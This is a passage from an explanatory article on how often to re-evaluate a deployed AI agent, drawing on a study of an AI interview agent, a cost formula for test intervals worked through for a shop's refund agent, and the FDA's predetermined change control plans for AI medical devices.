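It also can't separate changes in the agent from changes in the mix of candidates, because the recordings include no information about the candidate or the job. According to the firm's other records, the share of interviews for software jobs rose from 17% in March to 27% in May. Referrals supplied 79% of applicants for jobs posted in April but 44% for jobs posted in August. If the later candidates had better internet connections, for instance, scores could have risen without the agent improving. Zhang and Esposito think changes in the candidates are unlikely to explain the whole rise, because the scores improved mainly in areas that the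 engineers had worked on.

Some of the critical failures may have been faults in the recordings. When a candidate reconnected during an interview, a second recording could overwrite the first, and a reviewer might have blamed the agent for the missing part. The paper's text also describes a decline in reviewers' overall impressions of the agent, but its regression results show a small rise that could be due to chance.

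The checklist missed a problem in a separate set of recordings, from versions the firm was testing before release. Over several weeks, the reviewers' average overall impression fell from 8.5 to 3.9 out of 10, while the index barely moved. The checklist did not cover whatever the reviewers disliked, so repeating it more often would not have helped.

Esposito, one of the authors, is micro1's Chief Economist, according to the Mohammed Bin Rashid School of Government's faculty profile, *Professor Mark Esposito*. That gives him an interest in the finding that the agent improved, so independent researchers should repeat the analysis before others rely on that finding. The paper does report results that are awkward for the firm, including the rise in critical failures after the April release. The lesson about reviewers doesn't depend on whether this agent improved.

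### How often to test

Zhang and Esposito also derive a formula for the best interval between tests. It balances the cost of testing against the losses from acting on old information.

Suppose that in each round of testing, the shop's employees rate 100 recent cases against a marking scheme, at a cost of 20 euros per case. The unit of quality is the standard deviation of a single case's score. The average of 100 cases then has a standard error of 1/√100 = 0.1 and a variance of 0.01. The formula uses these symbols:

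- h is the number of weeks between rounds.
- c is the cost of one round, here 2,000 euros.
- q is the variance that unrecorded changes add each week, here 0.01. Quality typically moves by 0.1 SD in one week and 0.2 SD in four, because variances add up and standard deviations don't.
- k is the weekly cost of uncertainty per unit of variance, here 10,000 euros.
- P is the variance that remains just after a round.

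The shop can estimate k from what a wrong estimate would cost. If k is 10,000, an estimate off by 0.3 SD costs 10,000 × 0.3² = 900 euros a week, perhaps because the agent keeps working alone after it has got worse.

The variance is P + qs when s weeks have passed since the last round. Its average over the whole interval is P + qh/2, so the total cost per week is:

c/h + k × (P + qh/2)

If P doesn't depend on the interval, the kP part is the same for every schedule and can be left out:

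cost per week that depends on the interval = c/h + kqh/2

Longer intervals make testing cheaper but old information more expensive. The total is lowest where its slope is zero:

−c/h² + kq/2 = 0

h = √(2c/(kq)) = √(2 × 2,000 / (10,000 × 0.01)) = √40 ≈ 6.3 weeks

These are the weekly costs in euros for several schedules:

| Weeks between rounds | Testing | Old information | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
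| 2 | 1,000 | 100 | 1,100 |
| 6.3 | 316 | 316 | 632 |
| 13 | 154 | 650 | 804 |
| 52 | 38 | 2,600 | 2,638 |

A quarterly test costs 27% more than the best schedule, and an annual test costs about four times as much.

The shop doesn't need a very precise answer, because an interval twice or half as long as the best one raises the cost by only 25%. Even the interview study's wide range for weekly movement, from about half to about twice the best estimate, would be tolerable. If the true value lies within that range, a schedule based on the best estimate would cost at most about 29% more than the ideal one.

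The interval between tests should shorten as the agent's workload grows. In Zhang and Esposito's model, k is proportional to the number of cases the agent handles. If the shop receives four times as many requests in December, k quadruples and the best interval halves to about three weeks.

To estimate q, the shop needs results from several rounds. The difference between two results includes real movement and the sampling error of both rounds, so for rounds h weeks apart:

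q = (average squared change between rounds − 2 × variance of one result) / h

If the average squared change between results four weeks apart is 0.06, then q = (0.06 − 0.02)/4 = 0.01. The shop should first adjust for any change of reviewers, or it will mistake the difference between reviewers for drift. A few rounds give only a rough estimate of q.

### When the interval formula fails

The formula assumes that sampling error is small compared with the drift between rounds. When it isn't, P depends on the interval too, and Zhang and Esposito give a longer expression:

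P = (√((qh)² + 4qhR) − qh) / 2

R is the variance of one round's result. The shop can put this P back into the total cost and find the interval that minimises it. With 100 cases per round, R is 0.01 and the best interval is 6.2 weeks, so the short formula is accurate enough. If the shop rates only 10 cases per round, for 200 euros, R is 0.1, and the short formula gives 2 weeks while the longer one gives 1.1 weeks. Results from such small rounds are useful mainly when combined, which works better when the rounds are close together in time.

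Sudden changes call for a different calculation. Suppose they arrive at a rate of r per week, each costs the shop L euros a week until the next round, and that round always detects it. A change goes undetected for h/2 weeks on average, so the cost per week is:

c/h + rLh/2

This has the same form as before, with rL in place of kq. If a change arrives every 20 weeks on average and costs 2,000 euros a week, rL is 0.05 × 2,000 = 100 and the best interval is again 6.3 weeks. A regular schedule can therefore still work when changes are sudden, but the shop needs to know how often they happen. The interview study found one unexplained jump in about 19 weeks, which is far too little data to establish a rate.

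A real test will often miss small changes too. By the 2.8 rule for the smallest detectable change, two rounds of 100 cases each can reliably detect only changes of about 2.8 × √(0.01 + 0.01) ≈ 0.4 SD or more.

The formula is also unsuitable for rare disasters, because it assumes that costs grow with the square of the error. If the shop worries that the agent might refund thousands of orders by mistake, a daily limit on payments will protect it better than a slightly shorter interval.

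Finally, testing has value only if someone can act on the result. Zhang and Esposito prove within their model that a test is worth nothing if the organisation would do the same thing whatever the test found. At micro1, reviewers delivered results every two weeks, but the agent changed only three times in five months. The firm may have been short of engineering time rather than information, or it may prefer to release changes together. The shop can act on a bad result the same day by bringing back the approval step, even if its supplier is slow.

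### The useful life of a result

The best interval depends on costs. A separate calculation shows how long a result remains informative, whatever the next test costs. Let D be the size of change that matters to the shop. A result's useful life ends when the uncertainty has grown as large as D, which means that the variance equals D²:

P + qs = D²

useful life = (D² − P)/q

If a change of D = 0.3 SD matters, and P and q are both 0.01, the useful life is (0.09 − 0.01)/0.01 = 8 weeks. The interview study's five weeks comes from the same formula, with D = 0.20 and a weekly movement of 0.086, so q = 0.086². The study's forecasts imply that P was about 0.003, which gives (0.04 − 0.003)/0.086² ≈ 5 weeks.

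This standard is lenient. After eight weeks, the shop's uncertainty has a standard deviation of 0.3. If the errors are normally distributed, there is about a 16% chance that the agent's quality is more than 0.3 SD below the last result. A shop that will accept only a 5% chance has to divide D by 1.645 before using the formula, which shortens the useful life to 2.3 weeks.

A result can also be too imprecise to use, even when it is new. With only 10 cases, one result has a variance of 0.1, more than the 0.09 the shop can accept.

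In the main example, the shop tests every 6.3 weeks, before the eight weeks are up. But if each round cost 8,000 euros, the best interval would be 12.6 weeks. For more than four of those weeks, the staff would rely on a result that couldn't rule out a change they consider important. They would have to find a cheaper test, keep the approval step, or accept the risk.

### Scheduled tests and tests after a known change

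The shop can test on fixed dates, after particular events, or both. If it tests only on fixed dates, a change made the day after a round can go unnoticed for six weeks, even if everyone knew the supplier was replacing the model. Testing only after known events misses changes that nobody reported. If micro1 had tested its agent only after logged releases, it would not have tested again between the April release and 16 July, more than six weeks after the unexplained jump. That jump was an improvement, but the firm would have missed a decline too.

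Zhang and Esposito therefore suggest testing routinely after every release and using only the unexplained movement to decide how often to test in between. A firm with better records should have less unexplained movement, so it can wait longer between scheduled tests.

The shop has reason to test again when the model its agent uses changes. A supplier's announcement doesn't always mean that it has. On 23 April, the supplier of micro1's model launched a new version, but micro1 kept using the old one. The adjusted index changed by only 0.02 SD around that date.

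Different events also make different parts of the evidence out of date, so many of them don't require a full round of testing:

| Event | What the shop should renew |
|---|---|
| The supplier replaces the model | The full test of 400 requests |
| The shop changes its return policy | The answer key and the agent's instructions, then a new run |
| The shop starts to sell furniture | A new set of furniture requests |
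| A new employee starts checking decisions | A set of decisions that both old and new employees check |
| No known change for six weeks | The regular check of recent cases |

If a test after an event covers everything in the regular check, the shop can restart the six-week count from the date of that test. A test of furniture requests alone gives little evidence about the agent's other work, so the regular check should stay on its original date.

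The shop can also use its monitoring data to trigger a test, for example when the share of complex requests rises above a limit. The limit mustn't be too sensitive, because staff who run one statistical check a week at the usual 5% level can expect two or three false alarms a year even if nothing changes. A sensible response to an alarm is to look quickly at 20 or 30 recent cases, then run a full round of tests if they look wrong.

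### Planned changes to AI medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has rules about which changes to a medical device need new evidence. A manufacturer must generally apply to the FDA again before making a change that affects a device's intended use or could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. AI developers update their products often, so the FDA also lets manufacturers get a set of changes approved in advance.

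The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). The manufacturer submits a plan that describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and what benefits and risks they bring. The FDA reviews this plan together with the device. Under the FDA's 2024 version of the guidance, a manufacturer that wants to change a device with an approved plan works through the following questions:

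1. Does the plan include this change, and has the manufacturer followed the methods in the plan? If so, it can make the change without a new application, but it still has to run the planned tests and document the results.
2. Does the plan include the change, but the manufacturer did not follow the methods or the device failed to meet the performance criteria? A new application is then likely to be necessary.
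3. Is the change missing from the plan? The manufacturer then has to assess it under the ordinary rules, and a significant change will probably need a new application.

Suppose a manufacturer plans to retrain a program that reads chest X-rays, and the plan requires the new version to find at least 95% of collapsed lungs in a fresh set of images. The manufacturer can release the new version under the plan if it finds 96% and meets the plan's other requirements, but not if it finds 93%. If the plan covers only adults, the manufacturer can't use it to extend the program to children.

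With an approved plan, the manufacturer therefore avoids a new review but must still produce new evidence. In the 2024 text, the FDA also recommends that plans contain only a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test, so a general promise to improve the model would not qualify. Changing the plan itself generally requires a new application. The guidance is not binding, but it explains how the FDA applies binding laws and regulations. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025), a law firm's summary of the current version, confirms that the guidance still covers when a change requires a new application.

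Regulators in other countries may adopt similar plans. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum has finalised principles for these plans, according to *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*, an article from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists.

The shop could write a similar plan for its refund agent. For example, it might decide to adopt a new version of the model if that version gets at least 388 of the 400 test requests right and wrongly pays out no more than 60 euros in total. Setting these limits before seeing any results makes it harder for staff to excuse a disappointing score because they like the new version. The plan should also list the changes it doesn't cover, such as orders over 200 euros or requests in German, which would need a new claim and a new test.

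These plans deal with changes that a manufacturer makes on purpose. A hospital's patients can change while the device stays the same, and the plans will not reveal that. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, including language models, and asked for comments on how to monitor these devices after release.
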